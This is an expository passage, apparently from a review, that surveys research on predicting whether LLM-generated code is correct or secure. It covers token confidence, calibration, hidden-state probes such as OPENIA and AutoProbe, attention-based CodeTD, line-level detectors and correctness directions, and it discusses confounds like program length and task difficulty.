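An average over hundreds of tokens may hide an error in a single one, so the least confident 10% of tokens should show such errors better. On HumanEval+, they separate passing from failing programs more clearly than the average does for all four models. On MBPP+, the difference is small, and for DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder it is not statistically significant. On BigCodeBench, the reversal becomes larger. CodeLlama's least confident tokens have an average probability of 0.73 in failing programs, compared with 0.60 in passing ones.

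Results were more encouraging for larger models. In *Code Is More Than Text*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and scored each program by the average entropy of its five most uncertain tokens. For Qwen3-14B, this score reached an AUC of 0.813 on the introductory problems of APPS, a collection of competition-style tasks, and 0.798 on its harder interview problems. Token probabilities can therefore be informative even on difficult problems. The AUC was lower on the simpler tasks of HumanEval (0.729) and MBPP (0.570).

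Program length could explain part of this pattern. The five highest values among 400 tokens will usually exceed the five highest among 40, so the score tends to rise with length even if the model is no less certain at each step. Harder problems tend to need longer programs, so where length varies a lot, the score could predict errors partly because it rises with length. Length would help less on MBPP, where most solutions are a few lines long. Averaging over the least confident 10% of tokens avoids most of this problem because the number of tokens averaged grows with the program.

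Shi and colleagues calculated entropy separately for code and comments. Entropy predicted wrong programs with an AUC of 0.716 for code tokens and 0.375 for comment tokens. Higher entropy in the comments tended to go with correct programs, so including comments weakens the signal.

### What instruction tuning changes

Developers mostly use instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+ to see how this training affects confidence.

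Tuning made both models more confident in their failing programs. For OpenCoder, average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and entropy fell by about half. Confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the separation between the two groups hardly changed. The AUC of average confidence went from 0.523 to 0.509, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.09 to +0.07.

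Tuning raised DeepSeek-Coder's AUC from 0.439, which is worse than guessing, to 0.565. The interval for this change, +0.04 to +0.21, excludes zero. Overconfidence and poor ranking are therefore separate problems, since a model can become more confident in its wrong programs while its confidence gets better at separating them from right ones. The base and tuned versions fail on different tasks, so some of the change may come from which programs are in the right and wrong groups.

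### Why calibration helps so little

Rathnasuriya and Yang tried two standard methods for correcting a model's overconfidence by rescaling its confidence to match the observed pass rate. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that turns each score into a probability of passing, and isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve that moves in only one direction. They fitted both on 80% of the programs and tested them on the remaining 20%, rotating the groups so that every program was in the test group once.

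They judged the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability of passing, and y is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. A lower Brier score is better. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of average confidence from 0.856 to 0.061, which looks like a large improvement.

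But a forecast that ignores the programs would do just as well. If r is the pass rate, predicting r for every program gives a Brier score of r(1 − r), which here is also about 0.061. The Brier skill score measures improvement over that forecast:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (r(1 − r))

A skill of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. CodeLlama's skill was 0.001. Before calibration, its confidence implied that about 95% of its programs would pass, but fewer than 7% did. Calibration corrected the overall level of the forecasts but did not help identify the few programs that passed.

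The highest skill on either benchmark was 0.041, for QwenCoder's least confident tokens on MBPP+. Scores with low skill can still contain some information about correctness. If half of all programs pass and confidence follows equally wide bell curves for passing and failing programs, an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to a skill of only about 0.03. The calibration results therefore agree with the weak rankings found earlier, and describe how far a developer could trust an individual forecast.

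Even with 50 attempts at each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, CodeLlama left about 90 unsolved, and the other models each left between 45 and 57. Most tasks were either solved reliably or not at all, so success varied much more between tasks than between attempts at the same task.

### Effective rank

Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked for a difference in the hidden states. They ran each prompt and its program through the model again and, at every layer, put the hidden states of the program's tokens in a matrix, one row per token. They then computed the matrix's effective rank, which measures how many directions the hidden states spread over.

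Any matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how far its rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value sᵢ by their total gives shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_r)

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4. If one value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

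Rathnasuriya and Yang compared passing and failing programs from CodeLlama and QwenCoder on HumanEval+. In both models, failing programs had a higher effective rank in many middle and later layers. They report the direction of the difference but no AUC or significance test, and they did not use effective rank to predict whether unseen programs would pass. They present the result as exploratory evidence that hidden states may contain information about correctness that token confidence does not show.

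Program length is the most serious alternative explanation. A matrix with 60 rows has at most 60 non-zero singular values, so a program of 60 tokens cannot have an effective rank above 60. These models' hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so for ordinary programs the number of tokens sets the limit. If failing programs were longer on average, as they may well be on harder tasks, that alone could give them a higher effective rank. Rathnasuriya and Yang did not control for length. Comparing equally long stretches of code, or testing whether effective rank predicts failure better than token count does, would help show whether length explains the difference.

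The choice of benchmark also weakens the contrast between effective rank and token confidence. On HumanEval+, confidence differed significantly between passing and failing programs for both models. Hidden states would be most useful on BigCodeBench, where confidence was higher for failing programs, but effective rank was not measured there.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

Some confident errors never show up as failed functional tests. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, studied programs that do what the task asks but fail a separate security test. A function might hash a password correctly but leave out the salt, the random data that stops an attacker from looking up common passwords in a precomputed table. Such a program counts as correct under the definition used in most probe experiments.

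They collected 899 tasks with both kinds of test, mostly in Python, and generated programs with 11 open models and GPT-4.1-mini. Among the open models, 24 to 60% of working programs were insecure. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the figure was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Token confidence only weakly predicted which programs were insecure, with an AUC of 0.61. The AUC was 0.47 on tasks from CWEval and 0.40 on edits made by coding agents. Knowing only which type of vulnerability a task tests for gave an AUC of 0.77. Token confidence helped somewhat when choosing among six programs for the same task. When a model had produced both secure and insecure working programs, picking the one with the highest token confidence gave a secure program 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick.

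Rahman and colleagues also prove a limit on what confidently written code can show. Let W be a stretch of the program, such as one statement. Then, given the prompt and the code before W,

information in W about security ≤ expected sum of the entropies of the tokens in W.

The proof uses two facts: a piece of text cannot carry more information about anything than its own entropy, and the entropy of a sequence is the expected sum of the entropies at each step. If a statement has ten tokens with an entropy of 0.01 bits each, it can provide at most 0.1 bits about whether the program is secure, while settling that question takes 1 bit if the odds are even.

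The bound is narrow because it treats the prompt and the earlier code as known. Under it, a near-certain statement can reveal little about which of several attempts at the same task will be secure. If a model leaves out the salt in every sample, for example, the prompt already determines the outcome and the tokens add no information. A reader who knows what secure code looks like can still see the flaw, and a probe may still distinguish tasks that the model handles securely from tasks that it does not.

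For 86% of the insecure working programs, all the other samples from the same model, at the same task and temperature, were also insecure. Each program had at most two such samples, so this is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem, but it still means that a method relying on disagreement between samples would have little disagreement to use.

SPLASH instead has a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model review the finished code. The model receives each program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once to review its style, and each time SPLASH measures the probability that it copies each token unchanged. Where this probability is much lower under the security instructions, the reviewer would probably have written something else for security reasons. SPLASH adds up these differences within each statement and picks the program whose worst statement has the lowest total.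 When choosing among six programs, it picked a secure one 74% of the time. Asking the same reviewer whether the code was vulnerable worked equally well. The vulnerable statement had the highest total in 58% of insecure programs. The writing model's own uncertainty was highest at that statement in only 5%, below the 9% expected from ranking statements at random.

When the open models reviewed their own programs, they chose a secure one 67.5% of the time. Eight of the 11 did better this way than with their token confidence, but several of the smaller models did worse. A capable model can therefore have usable knowledge of a flaw that isn't reflected in its token probabilities as it writes, though we can't tell from this experiment whether its hidden states contained that knowledge at the time.

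### Asking the model how sure it is

A model's stated confidence can be used without token probabilities or hidden states. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried a simple version by telling the models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". In their example, OpenCoder was asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. It wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares rather than answering "I don't know". Rathnasuriya and Yang report the same tendency in the other models but do not count how often it occurred.

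*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested self-assessments on a much larger scale, with 12 models and 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as its effort and its ability to do the task. The hard coding tasks were 332 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench Pro. A program only had to pass half of its tests to count as correct.

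Across all the tasks, effort was usually the best predictor of failure, with wrong answers tending to have higher effort. On the hard coding problems, confidence was most often the best of the seven predictors. Confidence was still much too high on hard tasks in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.20 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 0.63 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Part of the problem is that 37% of all confidence ratings were a full 10, and equal ratings cannot be used to rank answers.

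Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked for two of the confounds that affect hidden states, length and difficulty. On the hard tasks, stated confidence still predicted correctness in all 12 models after they controlled for the length of the prompt and the response. To measure difficulty, they asked Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, to rate how hard each problem would be for a language model. When they also controlled for this rating, confidence remained a significant predictor in only six models, and its average contribution to the fit fell from 0.067 to 0.011. In this data, then, much of the information that stated confidence gives about correctness is also in another model's difficulty ratings. The data pool coding with seven other subjects, so the share for code alone could be different.

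## Classifiers trained on the hidden states of finished programs

The simplest way to test whether hidden states contain more information than token probabilities is to let a model finish a program, then train a classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether the program passes its tests. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this with a detector called OPENIA in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*. Later detectors use more of the model's activity, and one tries to identify which line is wrong.

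### One vector per program

Bui and colleagues used five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes of DeepSeek Coder, two of Code Llama, and Magicoder. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval. DevEval has 1,825 functions to complete inside existing code repositories. For the main experiments, the researchers stored one hidden state per program, the last layer's vector at the last token of the response. Models often add a short explanation after their code, so this token may not be part of the program.

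The classifier is a small neural network that takes the hidden state and predicts whether the program is correct, using two layers of 128 and 64 units. It trains in about a minute and classifies a program in 0.6 milliseconds. For comparison, Bui and colleagues used two other models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, to turn the text of the finished code into embeddings, and trained networks of the same shape on those. These networks show how much a detector can learn from the program's text alone. They also asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, whether each program was correct.

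In the first experiment, the classifiers were trained on programs for 90% of a benchmark's tasks and tested on programs for the other 10%. OPENIA's accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.79. For Code Llama 7B, about half of the test programs were correct, so its accuracy of 0.75 is well above guessing. For every model except Magicoder, OPENIA beat the better of the two text-embedding classifiers by 5 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that hidden states contain information that those embeddings lack.

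The next two experiments were harder. In one, the researchers trained OPENIA on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. In the other, they trained and tested it on DevEval. The table compares OPENIA's accuracy with the accuracy of labeling every program correct or every program incorrect, whichever is right more often. This baseline comes from the full datasets, so for DevEval it may differ slightly from the baseline for the test portion alone.

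| Test programs | Model | Share correct | Same verdict for all | CodeT5+ | OPENIA | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| HumanEval | Code Llama 7B | 39% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| HumanEval | Code Llama 13B | 41% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| HumanEval | Magicoder 7B | 73% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
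| DevEval | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 12% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DevEval | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 25% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| DevEval | Code Llama 7B | 20% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| DevEval | Code Llama 13B | 16% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DevEval | Magicoder 7B | 24% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

On HumanEval, OPENIA did better than giving every program the same verdict for three models and much worse for the other two. Accepting every program from DeepSeek Coder 6.7B would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 65% for OPENIA. Bui and colleagues attribute the drop to the different prompt templates of the two benchmarks, which also affect the hidden states. In a preliminary test, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. OPENIA might still rank the programs well and do poorly only because its threshold is in the wrong place. An AUC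 would show this, but the researchers report only accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

The higher accuracies on DevEval are mostly due to the large share of failing programs. For all five models, OPENIA's accuracy is within about three points of what rejecting every program would score. Its F1 scores, which Bui and colleagues average over correct and incorrect programs in proportion to their numbers, show that it did learn something. For Code Llama 7B its F1 was 0.79, while rejecting every program would have scored about 0.67. The threefold improvement in F1 that they report on repository code is relative to DeepSeek Coder 1.3B's judgments of its own programs, which had an F1 of 0.27. OPENIA and CodeT5+ both scored 0.83 on those programs.

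Bui and colleagues also don't describe keeping programs for the same DevEval task together when dividing them into training and test sets. If they split the programs at random, OPENIA could have learned which tasks the model usually fails.

OPENIA may rely on difficulty even where tasks were separate. The researchers had the models rate the difficulty of the HumanEval tasks. OPENIA's F1 was 0.75 on easy tasks, about 0.60 on medium ones, and higher again on hard ones. A detector that only recognised difficulty would show the same pattern, because most attempts at easy tasks pass and most attempts at hard ones fail. The researchers instead suggest that the model's confidence is less distinct on medium tasks.

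When Bui and colleagues picked the candidate program with the highest OPENIA score for each task, the pass rate rose by one to six percentage points. On DevEval, for example, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's pass rate rose from 26% to 28%. OPENIA scores therefore seem to distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same task, but only slightly.

### Letting the detector choose its hidden states

On standalone functions, OPENIA did best with layer 16 of 32 for Code Llama 7B, layer 20 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and layer 28 for Magicoder, so the last token of the last layer is not always the best choice. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, introduced AutoProbe, which learns which hidden states to use.

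AutoProbe starts with four tokens, the first and last of the whole response and the first and last of the code. It takes their hidden states at regularly spaced layers. With every fourth layer of a 32-layer model, for example, this gives eight layers and 32 vectors. AutoProbe then gives each vector hᵢ a score, using one set of learned numbers w and a constant b:

sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

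αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n))

Three vectors with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. AutoProbe multiplies each vector by its weight and combines the results into one vector, for instance by adding them. A classifier like OPENIA's then predicts whether the program is correct. Training adjusts w and b together with the classifier, so vectors that help the prediction get larger weights. The scores depend on the vectors, so the weights can differ from program to program.

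Vu and colleagues trained separate detectors for whether a program is compilable, functionally correct, and secure. A program counts as compilable if the Python interpreter runs it without an error, and as functionally correct if it passes its tests. It counts as secure if neither Bandit nor CodeQL, two tools that search code for known kinds of vulnerability, raises an alert. The table gives average accuracies over six models, the five from the OPENIA experiments plus Code Gemma 7B. The fixed-verdict column again comes from the full datasets.

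| Property | Programs | Same verdict for all | OPENIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilable | Standalone | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Compilable | Repository | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Functionally correct | Standalone | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Functionally correct | Repository | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Secure | Standalone | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Choosing which hidden states to use improves predictions of functional correctness only slightly. AutoProbe scores about four points higher than OPENIA on standalone functions and about one point higher on repository code, though it does slightly worse on standalone functions for two of the six models. Vu and colleagues report a gain of up to 111% over asking each model to judge its own repository code, which gave an average accuracy of 0.39. As in the OPENIA experiments, the standalone training and test tasks come from different benchmarks, but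 the researchers don't describe how they split the repository tasks.

The gains are largest for security, at 1 to 13 points depending on the model. However, the two analysers raise alerts based on patterns in the code, so the text of a program largely determines its label. The text-embedding classifier based on CodeT5+ had an average accuracy of 0.81, slightly above OPENIA's. A developer could also run the analysers instead of using a classifier. A program that does almost nothing can count as secure under this definition, so we can't tell from these results whether AutoProbe would find flaws in code that otherwise works.

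When Vu and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones, F1 on Code Gemma's MBPP programs fell from 0.76 to 0.69. This comes from a single split with about 50 test tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Logistic regression worked as well as the neural network in the final step.

AutoProbe has to be retrained for each model. When the researchers trained it on two models and tested it on a third, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52 for Code Llama, and by smaller amounts for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder. It seemed to transfer better between programming languages, with an average F1 of 0.80 on a language that was not in the training data. But this test used translations of HumanEval, so the training data probably contained the same tasks in the other seven languages, and AutoProbe could have done well by recognising them.

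### Finding the wrong line

A developer who learns that a program is probably wrong still has to find the mistake. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scores each line. They needed programs with labeled lines, which are hard to find, so they created labels from Collu-Bench, a dataset that pairs incorrect programs written by language models with correct solutions to the same problems.

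The researchers label wrong lines using diff, a standard tool for comparing two versions of a file. Diff lists the lines to delete from the wrong program and the lines to add to correct it. The researchers label every line that diff deletes as wrong. Where diff only adds lines, they label the next existing line as wrong, because something is missing before it.

In one example, a function should return the N largest products of a number from one list and a number from another. The model's program multiplies only numbers at the same position in both lists, and only for the first N positions. Diff correctly marks the loop and the multiplication as wrong. But it also marks harmless differences, such as lines that use a variable named `sum` in the model's program and `num` in the reference solution. Measured against human labels for 205 programs, the diff labels had an F1 of 0.73, while labels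 from GPT-5.2 had 0.95.

The detector receives hidden states from several layers, the attention from each token to the tokens just before it, and token probabilities. A small Transformer combines these inputs, averages them over the tokens in a line, and outputs a score. It has 100 to 300 million parameters, many more than the classifier in OPENIA, and makes generation 10 to 30% slower.

Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how many of the flagged lines are wrong as the detector flags more lines. Guessing would score about 0.20 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, because 20% of its lines were wrong. The Transformer detector scored 0.21 with token probabilities alone, 0.49 with attention, 0.57 with hidden states and 0.61 with all three. A simpler network with hidden states alone also scored 0.57. Almost all of the information therefore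 came from inside the model, and the larger detector added little. On the usual AUC scale, the full detector scored 0.84.

These numbers partly reflect the noisy labels. When the researchers trained and tested the detector with GPT-5.2's labels instead, its PR-AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.50, while the PR-AUC of random guessing fell only from 0.20 to 0.17. Some of the original score may therefore have come from predicting where the model's style differs from the reference solution's.

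The results also depend on the type of task. A detector trained on both new Python functions and repairs to Java code scored 0.34 on the functions, where guessing scored 0.18, and 0.56 on the repairs, where guessing scored 0.26. A detector trained only on the Python functions scored 0.31 on the repairs, which means that much of what it had learned did not carry over.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and don't mention grouping programs by task. Half of the programs in the dataset are correct. If these include Collu-Bench's reference solutions, a wrong program could be in the training data while the solution to the same problem was in the test data. In that case, the detector could also have learned to tell the model's own code from someone else's.

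A good line detector should also identify incorrect functions. The researchers tested this by rejecting any function with a line that scored above 0.5. This rule rejected 40 of 86 incorrect functions and 36 of 119 correct ones, for an accuracy of 60%. Accepting every function would have given an accuracy of 58%. A different threshold might work better, but a high score on one line is weaker evidence of a failing function than the line-level AUC of 0.84 suggests.

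### How closely the code is tied to the prompt

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) used attention instead of hidden states. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, each with its own attention map. The researchers hypothesised that code goes wrong when the model loses track of the prompt, so they expected attention between the code and the prompt to be weaker in incorrect programs.

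CodeTD measures this by treating tokens as points and setting the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention between them. The prompt's tokens start as one connected group. CodeTD then gradually raises a distance limit and connects any two tokens within it. It records the distance at which each part of the code joins the prompt's group, either directly or through other code.

For example, a program might have three tokens. The first attends to a word in the prompt with a weight of 0.7, so it joins at a distance of 0.3. The second attends to the first with a weight of 0.6 and very little to the prompt, so it joins through the first at 0.4. The third token's largest attention weight is 0.1, so it joins at 0.9. The total is 1.6, or about 0.53 per token. A higher value means that the code is more loosely tied to the prompt. The full method also measures loops in the network of connections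 and the average attention of tokens to themselves. It computes these features for every head in every layer, and a set of decision trees uses them to predict whether the program is correct.

Voronkova and colleagues kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split. For five models with about 7 billion parameters, AUCs were 0.79 to 0.86 on HumanEval, where 26 to 66% of programs were correct, and 0.81 to 0.83 on MBPP, where 35 to 61% were correct. Predicting from prompt length or program length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.62 on every benchmark.

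On BigCodeBench, CodeTD's AUC was between 0.68 and 0.75 for four of the models, whose pass rates ranged from 22 to 37%, while token confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.57. CodeTD is therefore still useful on harder tasks, but less so than on easy ones. Some of the drop may be due to training data, since the researchers generated only one program per BigCodeBench task but 25 per HumanEval task. For the fifth model, StarCoder2, CodeTD's AUC was 0.84, but token confidence alone reached 0.79. Only about 67 of StarCoder2's programs passed, so both figures are uncertain.

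The topological features matter less than the idea behind CodeTD suggests. Using only each token's attention to itself gave an AUC of 0.84 for DeepSeek Coder on HumanEval, compared with 0.86 for the full method. Voronkova and colleagues report this comparison for four of their five models on HumanEval and MBPP, and the full method raised the AUC by at most about 0.04 and sometimes lowered it by 0.01. They also masked half of the tokens in the middle of each prompt and found that the pass rate fell sharply while most programs remained syntactically valid. They take this as evidence that weaker attention to the prompt causes wrong logic, but masking also removes information that the model needs.

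Some of the best features can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. In these models, a prompt token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention among prompt tokens is fixed before the model writes any code. For Code Llama on HumanEval, this feature from a single attention head reached an AUC of 0.75. Because it is the same for all 25 attempts at a task, it can only separate one task from another, like a probe on the prompt alone.

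CodeTD can also distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same task, though. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt at each HumanEval task, instead of a random one, raised DeepSeek Coder's pass rate from 39% to 57%. The other models gained 2 to 15 points on HumanEval, and all five gained 3 to 9 points on MBPP. The researchers sampled programs at a fairly high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, so some of the gain may come from avoiding obviously broken attempts.

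CodeTD performed worse when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. When it was trained on HumanEval and tested on MBPP, its AUCs were between 0.68 and 0.74, still higher than those of token confidence for all five models. When it was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, its AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and token confidence did better for two of the models.

Voronkova and colleagues also gave finished programs to a different model and computed CodeTD's features from that model's attention. For StarCoder2's programs, the AUC was 0.83 with StarCoder2's own attention and 0.92 with Magicoder's. For each of the four models they tested as writers, at least one other model's attention gave better results than the writer's own. Magicoder had no access to StarCoder2's uncertainty, so much of the signal must be available to any capable model that processes the task and the code, whether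 the signal reflects a flaw in the program or the difficulty of the task.

### Crashes and wrong logic

A detector would be less useful if it mainly caught syntax errors and crashes, because developers can find many of these with ordinary tools. Most failing programs in these benchmarks run but give a wrong answer, which fails an assertion in the tests. Voronkova and colleagues report that about 78% of incorrect programs fail this way.

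This makes it possible to rule out the least interesting explanation for a high AUC. A detector that ranked every crash below every correct program, but could only guess about wrong answers, would have an AUC of

0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61.

CodeTD's AUCs of about 0.8 on HumanEval and MBPP are far above this, so it must also distinguish many wrong answers from correct programs. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code without running it, had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64 on the three benchmarks.

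Voronkova et al. and Bui et al. both report results by type of error. The OPENIA results are F1 scores. Each error group contains only incorrect programs, so there can be no false alarms and precision is 1. The share of programs that OPENIA flagged is therefore F1 / (2 − F1). The table shows this share for OPENIA and the reported detection accuracy for CodeTD. The CodeTD results are for Code Llama 7B, and the program counts for OPENIA match that model's HumanEval programs.

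| Type of failure | Programs in the OPENIA test | Flagged by OPENIA | Detected by CodeTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (failed assertion) | 825 | 69% | 82% |
| Undefined name | 36 | 75% | 76% |
| Type error | 33 | 71% | 81% |
| Index out of range | 19 | 57% | 98% |
| Syntax error | not listed | not listed | 93% |

Both detectors catch wrong answers about as often as they catch undefined names and type errors. Index errors may not be especially hard to detect, since CodeTD found nearly all of them and the OPENIA result rests on only 19 programs. If they are, the reason may be that they depend on the input when the program runs, as Bui and colleagues suggest.

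A detector can reach a high detection rate more easily if it also rejects many correct programs. By the same calculation, OPENIA accepted only about 60% of the correct programs. CodeTD wrongly rejected 14.6% of all Code Llama's HumanEval programs. Since only 25.9% of the programs were correct, it rejected more than half of the correct ones. It wrongly accepted only 3.8% of all the programs. A higher threshold for rejecting code would reduce wrong rejections but let more incorrect programs through.

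There is less evidence for the other two detectors. Vu and colleagues describe a task on which three models made the same mistake as OpenCoder, writing clean code that checks for a sum of two squares instead of a difference. AutoProbe rejected all three programs, while OPENIA rejected only Code Llama's. But the task comes from MBPP, which they used for training in their standalone experiment, so it may not have been new to the detectors.

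Andriushchenko and colleagues examined the line detector's mistakes by hand. The faulty functions it missed often involved a misunderstanding of the task, missing details in the prompt, or complex bugs in logic and data structures. Its false alarms included statements spread over several lines and working code that could have been simpler.

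## A correctness direction found by contrasting right and wrong programs

A classifier trained on programs from many tasks can do well by recognising hard tasks. One way to prevent this is to train on pairs, each with a right and a wrong program for the same task. The two programs share a task description, so subtracting one's hidden state from the other's removes much of what the task contributes, including its difficulty. *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to look for a correctness direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which right programs tend to score higher than wrong ones. The conference version, presented in April 2026, is titled *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. The method comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which used it to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness in ordinary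 text.

### From pairs of programs to a direction

One of the paper's examples is the program described earlier that should sum the odd values at even positions but visits the odd positions instead. The right program is the benchmark's reference solution, a single line that goes through the list and keeps the values that meet both conditions. CodeLlama gave the wrong program the higher probability, and its stated confidence was no higher for the right one.

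To build the direction, the researchers put each program in a prompt that contains only the task and the code, with no mention of correctness. The model reads the prompt but writes nothing, and they store the hidden state of the last token at every layer. At a given layer, the difference for pair i is

dᵢ = h(right program) − h(wrong program).

They do this for several tasks, subtract the average difference d̄ from each dᵢ, and apply principal component analysis. Its first component is the direction v, of length 1, along which the remaining differences vary most. In other words, v maximises

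Σ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))².

The method ignores every other direction. In a follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues, a partly different team, explain that the method isolates correctness if correctness causes most of the variation between the paired programs. If length or formatting causes more of the variation, the method finds a direction that tracks length or formatting instead.

The analysis doesn't determine which end of the direction v means "correct", because v and −v fit equally well. The researchers use the labels to decide, flipping the sign of v if most right programs have low values along it. They then choose the layer where the direction most often scores the right program higher than the wrong one on a separate set of pairs.

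To score a new program, they use a different prompt, in which they ask the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code. The prompt ends just before the model would answer. The score is the dot product of v and the last token's hidden state. No threshold marks a program as correct, so the scores are only useful for comparing programs. In the example, the right program got the higher score.

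Subtracting the average difference can remove what distinguishes right programs from wrong ones. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and four pairs had the differences (4, 2), (4, −2), (4, 1) and (4, −1). The right program is always 4 higher in the first dimension. Subtracting the average difference, (4, 0), leaves variation only in the second dimension, where right programs are not consistently higher, so the first component would point along that dimension. Reversing the order of subtraction in the second and fourth pairs avoids the problem, because the average becomes (0, 1.5) and the first component points along the first dimension. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues don't mention varying the order. If they always subtracted wrong from right, their method discarded the average difference between right and wrong programs and could only pick up correctness where the size of the difference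 varied from pair to pair.

### One correct program among four

In the first experiment, a model had to identify the one correct program among four candidates for the same task. The correct candidate was the benchmark's reference solution. For BigCodeBench, the wrong ones came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the researchers could use only the 457 tasks that all three had failed. For HumanEval, they sampled wrong programs from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and found enough for 151 tasks.

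They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of ten splits, they used 10% of a benchmark's tasks to fit the direction, 10% to choose the layer and 80% for testing, so a direction came from only 46 pairs on BigCodeBench and 15 on HumanEval. They also fitted directions on 24 pairs from MBPP+, with failed attempts by GPT-4 as the wrong programs, and on five pairs from a synthetic set of tasks for which Llama-3.2-11B had written both the right and the wrong program.

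For comparison, they chose the program with the highest token confidence, which here means the average log-probability that the tested model gives to a program it did not write. They also measured stated confidence in two ways, on a seven-level scale and as the model's probability of answering "True" when asked whether the code is correct. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose the correct program. Guessing would score 25%.

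| Benchmark | Model | Token confidence | Stated, seven levels | Stated, true/false | Direction from same benchmark | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 40.2 | 12.2 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
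| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 | 39.6 | 63.0 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 25.5 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 | 35.1 | 47.8 |

With a direction from the same benchmark, the models were right 50 to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench and 41 to 61% on HumanEval. For every model, this was significantly better than token confidence and both kinds of stated confidence. Choosing the best layer in hindsight would have raised CodeLlama's HumanEval result from 41% to 53% and OpenCoder's from 44% to 57%, but fifteen pairs are too few to choose reliably among dozens of layers.

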